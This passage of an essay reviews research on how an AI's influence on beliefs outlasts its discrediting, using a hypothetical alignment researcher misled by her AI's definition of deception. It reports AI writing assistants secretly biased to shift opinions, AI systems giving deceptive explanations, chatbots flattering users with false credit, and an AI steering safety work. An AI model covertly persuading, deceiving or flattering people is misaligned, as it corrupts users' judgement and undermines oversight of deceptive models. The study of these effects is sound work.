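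The study also had no students who wrote an explanation and were not debriefed, so writing may have made the belief stronger to begin with, leaving more of it after the same loss. Davies (1997), in *Belief Persistence after Evidential Discrediting*, offers some evidence against this. After an outcome was discredited, people who had thought up their own explanation for it kept believing in the outcome more than people who had read an explanation. Davies found no such difference when the outcome was not discredited. The result held even when the explanations people read were better than the ones people wrote.

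Davies also found that people who had produced an explanation came up with fewer reasons on the other side. Anderson and New, in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, similarly suggest that belief depends on which causal arguments come to mind most readily. If so, an argument that isn't especially good can still sustain a belief, as long as the person has it ready and has never worked out a rival. The kind of explanation may matter too. In the first firefighter experiment, students who wrote down a general principle, such as the need to brave danger to save lives, held on to their theory more than students who only restated the two cases. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant by itself.

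Beliefs don't always survive like this. *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere* (Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler, 2013) found in three experiments that discrediting favourable information about politicians led to a "punishment effect" instead. But people can resent a politician more easily than a theory about firefighters. Hanna could turn sharply against the AI and still keep her definition of deception.

### Writing with a biased assistant

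The firefighter students wrote their explanations alone, but Hanna drafted many of hers with the AI, which could supply both the conclusion and the start of an argument for it.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, first demonstrated that an AI writing assistant can change what the writer thinks. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. Whenever the writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept one word at a time.

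People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. A survey after the writing showed a weaker effect on people's opinions, about 0.2 standard deviations for each assistant, compared with about 0.5 in the writing itself. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

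Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with it, and 30% of those who probably disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. The essays favored the assistant's view from the first sentence, which is hard to explain if good arguments were gradually persuading the writers.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether telling people about the bias would help. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in some detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

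In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. As they wrote, one group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than those of people who wrote without help. Another group saw the AI's arguments as a fixed list before they began to write, and their opinions moved less. Since both groups wrote an essay, the act of writing can't be the whole explanation. Receiving the suggestions while still working out what to say seems to matter.

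About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This group may well have started out more sceptical of testing than average, since people in the 2023 experiment who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. That would make the shift more striking. Never pasting an AI's text into a paper therefore doesn't protect a researcher from being influenced by it.

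The second experiment had 1,097 participants and a better design, because the researchers recorded everyone's opinion weeks before the writing. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and the assistant ran on GPT-4. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not change. Warning some participants about the bias before they started did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it straight after they finished.

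As far as this evidence shows, R was close to 1 after the debriefing, compared with only 0.38 after the source was discredited in Ecker's first experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that most people who wrote with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them, so they saw nothing to correct. The debriefing also did not address the arguments themselves, and a biased assistant can still make a sound point about standardized tests.

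Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to isolate the psychological mechanism. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the AI's points fresher in mind. If the points were only fresher in mind, the shift should fade sooner than a change of view that a person has built on. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so their data can't be used to distinguish these explanations by how long the shift lasts.

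### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own reason

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the writing process in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased AI assistant, playing back each session and pausing to ask what the person had been thinking. People ordinarily begin an essay by searching their memory for something to say. In these sessions, a suggestion often appeared before they had finished searching, and they began to judge it instead. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading."

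Participants needed little persuasion to accept the AI's suggestions. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because the criticisms "weren't wrong". Participants then supported the suggestions with their own material. Another participant accepted a bland sentence about social media connecting people all over the world, felt that it needed support, and wrote about personal experience. The experience was real and the writer chose to include it, but it supported a point that the AI had picked.

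Even people who rejected a suggestion often wrote a rebuttal, which kept them on the AI's topic. They felt in control throughout because they could delete or change the text, but they had no control over which ideas the AI offered them.

Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, and checked the idea against 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster, apparently because they spent much of the saved time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or fake news, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. In the words people typed themselves, the odds still rose by a factor of 1.65.

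Some of that association probably arose because the assistant continued whatever a person was writing, so someone already writing about loneliness would have seen more suggestions about loneliness. But essay topics also differed between the randomly assigned assistants, which the writers' prior interests can't explain. Bhat and colleagues caution that their work isn't strictly causal. They think it fits older research on self-persuasion, which found that people are more influenced by arguments they produce or develop themselves, particularly when they feel they are choosing freely. This would also explain why the firefighter students who had written an explanation were harder to debrief.

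### Explanations that deceive

A deceptive AI can also supply finished explanations. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a five-point scale. After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict of true or false and could revise their rating. Half saw only the verdicts, and the other half also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

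For news headlines, a bare false verdict raised belief in a false headline by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. The effect on true headlines was larger. A false verdict lowered belief in them by 1.72 points, and an explanation took off a further 0.72. (A trivia item that the paper gives as an example has its labels the wrong way round. It counts as true that an aeroplane's black box is black, when flight recorders are orange. The figures here come from the headlines.)

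Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because an honest verdict often agrees with what a person already thinks, leaving less to change. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it deserves less weight than the comparison between verdicts with and without reasons.

Participants were less inclined to believe a false headline when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict, even if the explanation was true. Hanna would probably be good at spotting such explanations. But an argument built from selected evidence, like her AI's advice, can still be logically valid.

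The experiment shows that the AI's feedback persuaded people, but not that their beliefs persisted after the AI was discredited. Danry and colleagues told participants at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive, but they report no ratings from after that point. Davies's results suggest that people give up an explanation more easily if they only read it than if they worked it out themselves. A deceptive AI might therefore have a more lasting effect on Hanna by giving her half an argument and letting her finish it than by giving her the whole argument.

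### Hanna's papers and talks

Suppose Hanna began her first paper on the tests by typing half a sentence about what they should detect, and the AI completed it with the definition. The definition looked right to her, and she added an example from her own experiments. Later she added a paragraph arguing that the definition is practical because researchers can look for a mismatch between what a model states and what it represents internally.

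At a conference, somebody asked about models that mislead with carefully selected truths. Hanna replied that this is a separate problem that needs its own tests, because whether a true statement misleads depends on who hears it. That is a decent answer, and the AI had no part in it. After the audit, she reviewed her reasons for the definition and found that none of them involved the AI or depended on its honesty.

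The AI supplied her 70% detection rate, which she used in planning but, unlike the definition, never had to defend. If belief perseverance works for researchers as it did for the firefighter students, the audit should reduce her confidence in the estimate more than in the definition, even though the gap in the definition could do more damage. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of belief.

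Hanna's beliefs may persevere less than those in the experiments, because her colleagues challenge her arguments, whereas nobody challenged the essays on fracking, and she has a professional interest in finding out that she is wrong. She also knows far more about her subject than most people know about voting rights for felons. However, she spent nine months on these ideas, while the writing task in the 2023 study took about six minutes. All of the co-writing experiments concern opinions on public issues, most measure them within a single session, and none tests what happens to a definition after a year of use. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, notes that nobody has yet tracked whether the thinking of scientists who use AI in their own field shifts without their noticing.

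It isn't clear whether giving the talks fixed the definition more firmly in Hanna's mind. Boninger and colleagues reported in 1990 that a persuasive message had a more lasting effect on people who expected to pass it on to someone else. In *The Transmitter-Persistence Effect*, Lassiter, Pezzo and Apple found this effect only when people prepared to pass the message on but never got to do so. They suggested that the unfinished task kept the message on people's minds. Boninger's team disputed this in *Effects of Transmitter Tuning on Attitude Change Persistence*. If Lassiter and colleagues are right, the talk that Hanna prepared and then had to cancel may have fixed the definition in her mind more firmly than the ones she gave.

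## Forgetting which ideas came from the AI

Suppose that after the audit Hanna decides to set aside every idea she got from the AI until she has checked it. She first has to work out which ideas those are. She may well remember the AI completing her sentence with the definition of deception, but it also made many smaller suggestions over nine months. For those she has to rely on source memory, her memory of where an idea came from. People often remember an idea after forgetting its source, as in the sleeper effect.

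### How people work out where an idea came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that most research on this subject uses. (This is Marcia Johnson, not Hollyn Johnson of the warehouse fire study.) According to the framework, memories aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from a memory's qualities, such as how much detail it contains about sights and sounds, the time and place, feelings, and the mental work they were doing. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that it must have been on the radio.

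The same kind of inference helps people tell their own ideas from other people's. Memories of things they heard or read usually contain more sensory detail, while memories of their own thoughts contain more traces of mental effort, but the two kinds overlap. People usually make the judgement quickly and without noticing. They often don't check it deliberately, for instance by asking whether they could have known a fact at the time.

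When people remember too vaguely where an idea came from, they guess from its content. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits that newspaper's politics. This works as long as sources behave as expected. If Hanna thinks of herself as cautious and the AI as bold, she will tend to credit herself with the AI's cautious ideas.

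Working with an AI weakens most of these cues. Its suggestions appear on the same screen as Hanna's notes and in much the same style, so one exchange looks like another. She then reworks them, which adds traces of her own mental effort to her memory of them.

### Claiming other people's ideas

In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy began the experimental study of unconscious plagiarism, in which people sincerely claim somebody else's idea as their own. Perfect and Stark (2012) describe the now-standard procedure in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*. People in a group take turns coming up with ideas, such as members of a category. Later they try to list only their own ideas, and then to think of ideas that nobody in the group has mentioned. Brown and Murphy found that people sometimes listed other people's ideas as their own and offered old ideas as new.

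The errors are fairly rare in simple tasks like these, at about 3% to 9%. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people who took turns with a "computer partner" finding words in a puzzle plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's volunteers had. The tasks also differed, so the computer was not necessarily the reason.

The figure of 3% to 9% comes from *The Eureka Error* (Preston and Wegner, 2007), which showed that a misleading cue can make these errors more common. The researchers told 26 Harvard students that they were taking turns solving anagrams with a partner in the next room. Each anagram appeared for four seconds, followed by its solution. On some turns the students squeezed a handgrip while looking at the anagram and let go when the solution appeared. They later claimed to have solved 10.5% of their partner's anagrams from those turns, compared with 2.8% to 6.2% when they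 had squeezed at other times, throughout or not at all.

Preston and Wegner propose that having an idea usually feels like effort followed by relief, so people take that feeling as a sign that the idea was theirs. They argue that distraction can't be the cause, because squeezing throughout was the most distracting condition and produced the fewest false claims. In further experiments, false claims declined when people paid attention to where the effort came from. Someone who struggles with a problem for an hour and then gets the answer from an AI also goes from effort to relief. However, solving five-letter anagrams is very different from doing alignment research, and participants in the experiment had no reason to care who solved each anagram.

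### Improving an idea

Researchers usually work on the ideas they hear. *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (Stark, Perfect and Newstead, 2005) tested how working on ideas affects people's memory of whose they were. After a group had produced ideas, each person pictured and rated some of them, thought up improvements to others, and heard others again. A week later, when people tried to list their own ideas, they were especially likely to include other people's ideas that they had improved. Picturing ideas did not have this effect, although people recalled their own ideas correctly just as often after picturing them as after improving them. The pattern was the same in a second experiment that offered money for avoiding plagiarism.

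In one of Perfect and Stark's 2012 experiments, 27 students in groups of four thought of unusual uses for objects such as a brick. They then wrote three improvements to each idea in some sets and left another set alone. When the students listed their own ideas a week later, other people's ideas made up 16% of those they listed from the set they had left alone and about 37% of those from the sets they had improved. In a similar experiment, 29 students proposed ways to improve their university and city, and the figures were 27% and 41%.

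These percentages are high partly because three quarters of the ideas in each set came from other people. In the first experiment, students improved 12 of other people's ideas for their own use and left another 12 alone. On average, they claimed 1.4 of the improved ideas as their own and 0.3 of the others. A few minutes spent improving ideas still increased the number they claimed about fivefold. Perfect and Stark report that in earlier studies, people who improved ideas on two occasions plagiarized up to 13 times as many.

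Improving an idea probably has this effect because thinking up an improvement is much like thinking up an idea, so it leaves similar traces in memory, and people later mistake one for the other. Experiments have tested three other explanations. One is that improved ideas are richer in detail, but when people pictured ideas that somebody else had already improved, they didn't claim more of them. Another is that better ideas are more tempting to claim, but telling people that judges had rated an idea highly made no difference to whether they later recalled it as theirs. The 2012 experiments tested a third, that people adapt ideas to their own lives and then recognize themselves in the result. Each student improved some ideas for their own use and others for an older adult, and students claimed as many of one kind as of the other.

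Having a low opinion of a source apparently doesn't help people remember which ideas came from it. In *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors* (Perfect, Field and Jones, 2009), volunteers worked with a partner who posed as either an expert or a novice but offered the same ideas in both roles. The partner's supposed expertise made no difference to how often volunteers recalled the partner's ideas as their own.

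People also make the opposite mistake and credit others with their own ideas. The usual procedure can't detect this, because participants list only their own contributions. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, asked 19 people to list both their own and a partner's contributions to categories such as fruit and sports. After a week, people credited about 17% of their own recalled answers to the partner and about 22% of the partner's to themselves. The difference was not statistically significant, so it gives little reason to think people are generally biased in their own favour.

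Improving an idea, however, seems to create such a bias. Hollins and colleagues recount that in the experiment with the supposed expert, people credited their own unimproved ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's as their own. When the ideas had been improved, they more often claimed their partner's. Much of Hanna's work with the AI's suggestions consisted of improving them, as it did for the participants in Bhat's interviews.

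### Remembering the source after a week

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) believe *The AI Memory Gap* is the first study to apply the source monitoring framework to generative AI. Its 184 American and British volunteers worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce ocean plastic waste or help employees spot scam emails, and entered five ideas of one to three keywords for each. They had to think of the ideas themselves for half of the problems and paste them from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini for the other half. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, using the chatbot half of the time. This produced four types of ideas, depending on whether the chatbot had helped with the idea, the sentence, both or neither.

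About a week later, the volunteers saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea, and then the sentence, on their own or with AI support, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than 10% had guessed beforehand that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work, so probably few had kept notes.

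| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea's source correctly remembered | Mean confidence | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 85 | 0.23 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 79 | 0.23 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80 | 0.00 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 80 | −0.09 |

When the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, people did worse than chance at remembering where the idea came from. They were better at remembering who wrote the sentences, with accuracy between 79% and 92%.

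Forgetting and guessing can't fully explain the 37.7%. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognized, and guessed "AI" 43% of the time when they didn't remember. Even someone who remembered nothing and guessed at that rate would have correctly attributed about 43% of the AI's ideas, so something must have actively misled people.

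The volunteers probably judged by whether the writing was their own. In the second session they saw the sentences without the original keywords, and 58% of them mentioned that writing style could help to identify the source. Style would mislead them if the AI had supplied the idea but they had written the sentence. When the AI had supplied both, they could get the right answer from style alone, so the 79.3% may exaggerate how much they remembered. Hanna would face the same problem if she reread her papers to find the AI's ideas, since she wrote most of the sentences herself.

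Some apparent errors may also be disagreements about what counts as the idea. In one example from the study, the AI supplied only the words "resilient infrastructure", and the volunteer wrote about strong buildings, roads and utilities that withstand storms and heatwaves, reduce repair costs and speed up recovery. The volunteer could fairly claim to have come up with much of the solution. The same goes for a researcher who turns a vague suggestion into a workable experiment.

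The volunteers' confidence was little help in spotting their errors. When the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were wrong far more often than in the other two conditions with AI, but about as confident. In that condition they were, if anything, slightly more confident when they were wrong. Hanna therefore can't solve the problem by checking only the ideas she feels unsure about. The volunteers also said they remembered working on 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about problems they had worked on, even though each contained a distinctive invented name.

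### Sorting the ideas from memory

Suppose Hanna remembers 100 ideas that came from the AI and 100 of her own, and that she developed and wrote up all of them herself. She discards every idea she thinks came from the AI. If her memory is as good as the volunteers', she will discard about 38 of the AI's ideas, keep about 62, and wrongly discard about 8 of her own.

She is left with 154 ideas that she believes are hers, and 40% of them came from the AI. If each of the AI's ideas had the same influence on her conclusions, about 62% of that influence would remain (R ≈ 0.62). This estimate leaves out the effects from the retraction experiments and assumes that she completely stops relying on an idea once she recognizes it as the AI's.

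Of the 46 ideas she discards, 38 came from the AI. That high proportion depends on how many of the 200 ideas the AI supplied. If it had supplied only 20, she would correctly discard about 8 of them and wrongly discard about 14 of her own.

The result also depends on who wrote up the ideas. If the AI had written up all 200, Hanna would find about 79 of its 100 but also discard about 36 of her own. A researcher who uses an AI only to polish prose may therefore later attribute their own ideas to it, and discard good work after the AI is discredited.

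If Hanna's lab interviewed its researchers about which ideas came from the AI, their answers would contain the same errors. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka similarly calls it unrealistic to expect students to disclose their use of AI from memory, and he thinks documenting the process from the start works better.

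Hanna's numbers could be quite different. The volunteers spent about 75 minutes producing 40 short ideas about problems someone else had chosen, and they had no stake in the ideas. Hanna built her career on some of hers, and she may remember exactly where she was when an important one came up. Several volunteers said sources were easier to remember for topics they already knew well. Unlike the volunteers, Hanna could also check her chat logs.

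On the other hand, Hanna has had nine months to forget instead of a week, and Perfect and Stark report that improving an idea has a larger effect after a longer delay. She improved the AI's ideas many times, whereas the volunteers wrote one sentence about each. The volunteers also had a list of sentences in front of them, while Hanna would first have to recall the ideas she wants to sort. She could probably list her factual claims and estimates, but she may never think of an intuition about which results look promising as an idea that came from somewhere. Any number I guessed for her would be too precise, because the study supports the direction of the problem much better than the figure of 62.

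### Attribution laundering

Chat systems may also encourage people to take credit for ideas that aren't theirs. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026), an essay written with Claude, calls this "attribution laundering". A user types a vague thought, and the system does most of the thinking, then credits the user with the result through phrases such as "building on your insight" or "as you noted".

Tuor's explanation is that developers train these systems partly on human preferences between replies. Suppose a user sends a muddled question. The system could reply that the user may be confusing two separate issues, or it could say that the user is touching on an important tension and then work out that tension for them. Tuor expects people to prefer the second reply almost every time, so training would reward systems for giving users undeserved credit. The people who compare the replies can't correct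 for this if they fall for the flattery too. Tuor also argues that users get worse at noticing the flattery over time, because each false credit further inflates their picture of what they contribute.

Tuor argues for this without running an experiment, and doesn't measure how often chat systems credit users in this way, whether people prefer such replies, or whether users believe them. Training on approval plausibly produces flattery, but that doesn't mean the flattery changes what people remember about who had an idea.

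Research on how people feel about text they wrote with AI is partly evidence against this kind of forgetting. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) summarizes studies in which people felt less ownership of a text when an AI had helped with the ideas or when they had written less of it themselves. But it mentions that people were more likely to claim authorship of a text when the help came from an AI than from a person. According to *Authorship Drift* (2026), few studies have measured both what people believe they contributed and what they actually contributed. Even those studies may not show whether people forget which ideas came from the AI, since a person can feel little ownership of an idea at first and still remember it as their own a week later.

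Tuor's essay is a small example of how hard it is to track whose ideas are whose. It marks Tuor's ideas in green, Claude's in blue and shared or uncertain ones in black, and an appendix lists the prompts. When Claude first assigned the colours, it credited Tuor with noticing a gap in the literature that Claude had found, which is the kind of mistake the essay complains about. Claude also failed to credit Tuor with the idea of using colours. Tuor corrected both mistakes but remained unsure how to separate their ideas.

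If Hanna's AI used phrases like "as you noted" to introduce ideas that weren't hers, she could mistake them for her own even when rereading her chat logs. She would have to check the messages she had typed.

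## Anchors, framings and research agendas

Even with complete logs and a perfect memory, Hanna could not list everything she took from the AI, because some of it was never a claim. A number she starts from, a habit of sorting results into good and bad, or a view about what to study next can shape her conclusions without being true or false, so her auditors cannot retract it as they would a false claim.

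### Starting from a number

Anchoring is the tendency of a number or position considered first to pull later estimates toward it. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number supposedly from a wheel of fortune, and then asked for a best estimate. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* recounts that people who got 65 estimated 45% on average, and people who got 10 estimated 25%. The 20-point difference between the estimates was more than a third of the 55-point difference between the arbitrary numbers.

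*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect remains large after correction for publication bias, which is extensive in this literature.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. This seems to happen mainly when people choose their own starting point, as when someone estimates the freezing point of vodka by starting from that of water (Langeborg and Eriksson, 2016, *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*). When an experimenter supplies the number, people show little sign of adjusting, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* adds to the evidence against adjustment.

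The main alternative is selective retrieval. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) suggests that an anchor brings to mind the ways the thing being estimated resembles it, and makes the differences harder to think of. If Hanna asks herself whether her tests really catch 70% of deceptive answers, she will first remember the deceptive answers they caught. More effort should help if she is merely adjusting too little, but if she is retrieving selectively, it may only remind her of more answers the tests caught.

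When people stay close to an AI's number, the cause may be deference rather than anchoring. Collins points out in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that people may defer to an AI unless they see a clear reason not to. Hanna had good reason to defer before the audit. Deference should end when she stops trusting the AI, but an anchor can keep influencing her judgment after that.

### Warnings, prizes and worthless sources

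Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether people can avoid anchoring when they try. Students received an arbitrary ID number, judged whether it was greater or less than the number of doctors in the local phone book, and then estimated the number of doctors. In one study of 58 students, some could win a dinner for two by giving the most accurate estimate. The prize did not reduce the effect of the ID number, although students competing for it thought they had been less influenced than other people.

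Another study, with 408 students, tested whether a warning would reduce the effect. The researchers told some students, correctly, that having a large number in mind would raise their estimates, and asked them not to let this happen. The control group, which saw no ID number, estimated 219 doctors on average. One group that had seen the number but not yet read a warning estimated 745. Three groups that learned the direction of the effect before comparing the ID number with the number of doctors averaged between 487 and 539. Measured against the 745 figure, a little over half of the effect remained after the warning. This is a rough calculation, because estimates varied a lot and the groups with an ID number did not differ significantly from one another, although all of them estimated significantly more doctors than the control group.

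Wilson and Brekke had earlier called this "mental contamination", an unwanted influence on judgement that a person cannot easily detect or control. To correct it, people must know that it is there, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and be able to change their response. The warnings told students the direction but not the size, and Hanna's auditors have told her about as much.

Later research is more encouraging. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 people, found that debiasing and less informative anchors reduced anchoring, while incentives did little. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* likewise reports smaller or null effects for random numbers. It also matters whether people consider the number as a possible answer. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to show that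 numbers in the background sway estimates. In the larger one, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original study. Hanna's 70% answers the exact question she is asking, so it is not a background number.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the source of an anchor matters. Langeborg and Eriksson gave 144 Swedish students numbers 30% above or below the truth for questions about general knowledge, people's ages and the number of objects in a jar. Some students were told that the numbers were random, some that they came from an expert with a good record, and the rest were told nothing about them. Langeborg and Eriksson had expected the expert's numbers to influence answers more, at least on general knowledge, but the effect was about the same in all three groups. They cite other studies in which people gave more weight to anchors from knowledgeable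 sources. In their own experiment, students learned about the source before seeing any numbers, so a number can still influence people who were told explicitly beforehand that it was meaningless.

### Errors that outlast the AI

People who work with an AI for months can learn its way of judging as well as its numbers. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed volunteers squares of dark and light cells that represented tissue samples, and asked them to diagnose an invented disease by deciding which colour was more common. Half of the volunteers also saw the recommendations of a simulated AI, which diagnosed 50 of the 60 samples correctly. It misdiagnosed every sample of one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

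In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, while those working alone misclassified 6%. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without help. People who had used the AI still got 18% of the difficult type wrong, while the others got 5% wrong. This gives a ratio of (18 − 5)/(35 − 6), or about 0.45. The ratio isn't quite R, because the researchers switched the AI off without discrediting it, but 58% of the people who had used it said they had noticed mistakes in its advice.

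A further experiment with 197 people found even more persistence. Volunteers who began with the AI misclassified 37% of the difficult samples while it was on and 33% once it was off, a drop that was not statistically significant. Volunteers who began alone misclassified only 7%. About 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI's mistakes. Participants knew the correct rule and could apply it by looking at the picture.

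Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned the AI's pattern, or may have got out of the habit of looking carefully and needed time to recover it. Inattention should wear off fairly quickly, but it doesn't easily explain the results for samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had never given advice. People who had worked with the AI classified more of these in the direction of its error than the others did (2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.2). Hanna's feeling that clean separations look promising and messy ones look like noise could likewise affect judgments of results the AI was never given.

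Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their earlier experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, but told some volunteers beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the difficult samples for the 243 people in the last of their three experiments.

| Group | While the AI was on | After it was off |
| --- | --- | --- |
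| Used the AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Used the AI after a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Worked alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

By the same calculation as before, about 0.58 of the AI's effect remained without the warning and 0.32 with it. The warning made little difference while people were using the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that it helped afterwards, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had worked alone, while the unwarned group did, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Their previous experiment, with 198 people, is better evidence for the warning, since later error rates were roughly 14% with it and 28% without it.

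The warning had no detectable effect on how people classified the evenly mixed samples in that earlier experiment, so it may protect people least where no rule gives the answer. People also estimated the AI's error rate fairly accurately. In the last experiment they put it at about 20%, and the actual rate was 17%. Evidently, people can know how often an AI errs without knowing which of their own judgements the AI has affected. Since the warnings came before anyone used the AI, these experiments can't show what happens when people learn about a bias only after picking it up, as Hanna did.

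### Human-AI feedback loops

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to an AI and back. Fifty volunteers briefly viewed sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the volunteers chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers. Because the answers were noisy, the network could predict them better by favouring the slightly more common answer, and it chose "sad" for 65% of new sets.

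Fifty other people then did the task alone and chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. Next they did it with the network, answering each set before seeing the network's answer so that they could not copy it. Their own answers still moved to 56.3% "sad" on average, and to 61.4% in the final block. Answers did not change significantly when the second opinions came from people instead of the network.

A research lab could create a similar loop by discarding Hanna's AI and training a replacement partly on notes and ratings from people who had worked with the old one. If the replacement then agreed with Hanna about which results look promising, she might take this as independent confirmation, even though the judgement had come from the old AI through her and her colleagues.

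Glickman and Sharot also found that people misjudge how much an AI affects them. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate by about as much as a biased one made them more biased, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. In another experiment, people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Shortly after the pictures were gone, they chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before, while a group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last.

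An AI may have more influence when it agrees with what people already lean towards. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) gave people AI recommendations about strangers' characters. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes strengthened people's stereotyping, while those that contradicted stereotypes could reverse it but carried over less well. The experiments measured influence only while people had the advice, but they suggest that an AI will influence researchers more easily when it tells them what they hope to hear.

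### Fixation on an example

Designers can get stuck on an example much as people get stuck on a number. David Jansson and Steven Smith called this *Design Fixation* in a 1991 paper. They gave designers problems such as inventing a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them a flawed example first. The designers who saw the example produced about as many designs as the others but used more of its features, including some that the instructions had ruled out.

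AI can make fixation worse. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. Some worked without help, some could search for images online, and some had an AI image generator. People with the image generator stayed closer to the example, and they had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people without help.

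That experiment ended while people still had the AI. *When ChatGPT is Gone* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 college students for a week and tested them again after 30 days. Those who used ChatGPT had more creative ideas while they had it, but lost this advantage without it. Their ideas also became more alike, and stayed that way without ChatGPT even though the creative advantage had disappeared. The study was small and used student exercises.

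Loss of variety is hard for any one person to notice, because each idea may be good and the loss shows only when somebody compares many people's ideas. If Hanna asks five colleagues for another way to define deception and all five have used the same AI, she may get her own definition back five times and conclude that it must be right.

### How a definition can protect an estimate

Hanna can at least measure her detection rate again. She can train models to deceive on known occasions, run her tests on them and count how many deceptive answers the tests catch. That count should stop the 70% anchor from influencing her estimate, whatever explains anchoring.

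But she first has to decide what counts as a deceptive answer. She defines it as one that the model represents internally as false, and she trains the models to give answers like this. Her tests catch 70 of 100 such answers, and the AI's estimate appears to have passed a careful check.

Suppose, though, that in ordinary use 60 of every 100 deceptive answers are false statements and the other 40 mislead with carefully selected truths. If the tests catch 70% of the false statements and none of the misleading truths, they catch 42 of the 100. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many answers would make Hanna more certain of the 70%, but it would not show her that the tests catch only 42% of deceptive answers. The 70% was correct under the AI's definition of deception, so checking it could not reveal the problem with the definition.

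Her intuition about messy results could hide it further. If a few misleading truths got into her data by accident, her tests would probably give unclear readings on them, which she has learned to treat as noise.

### Questions nobody asked

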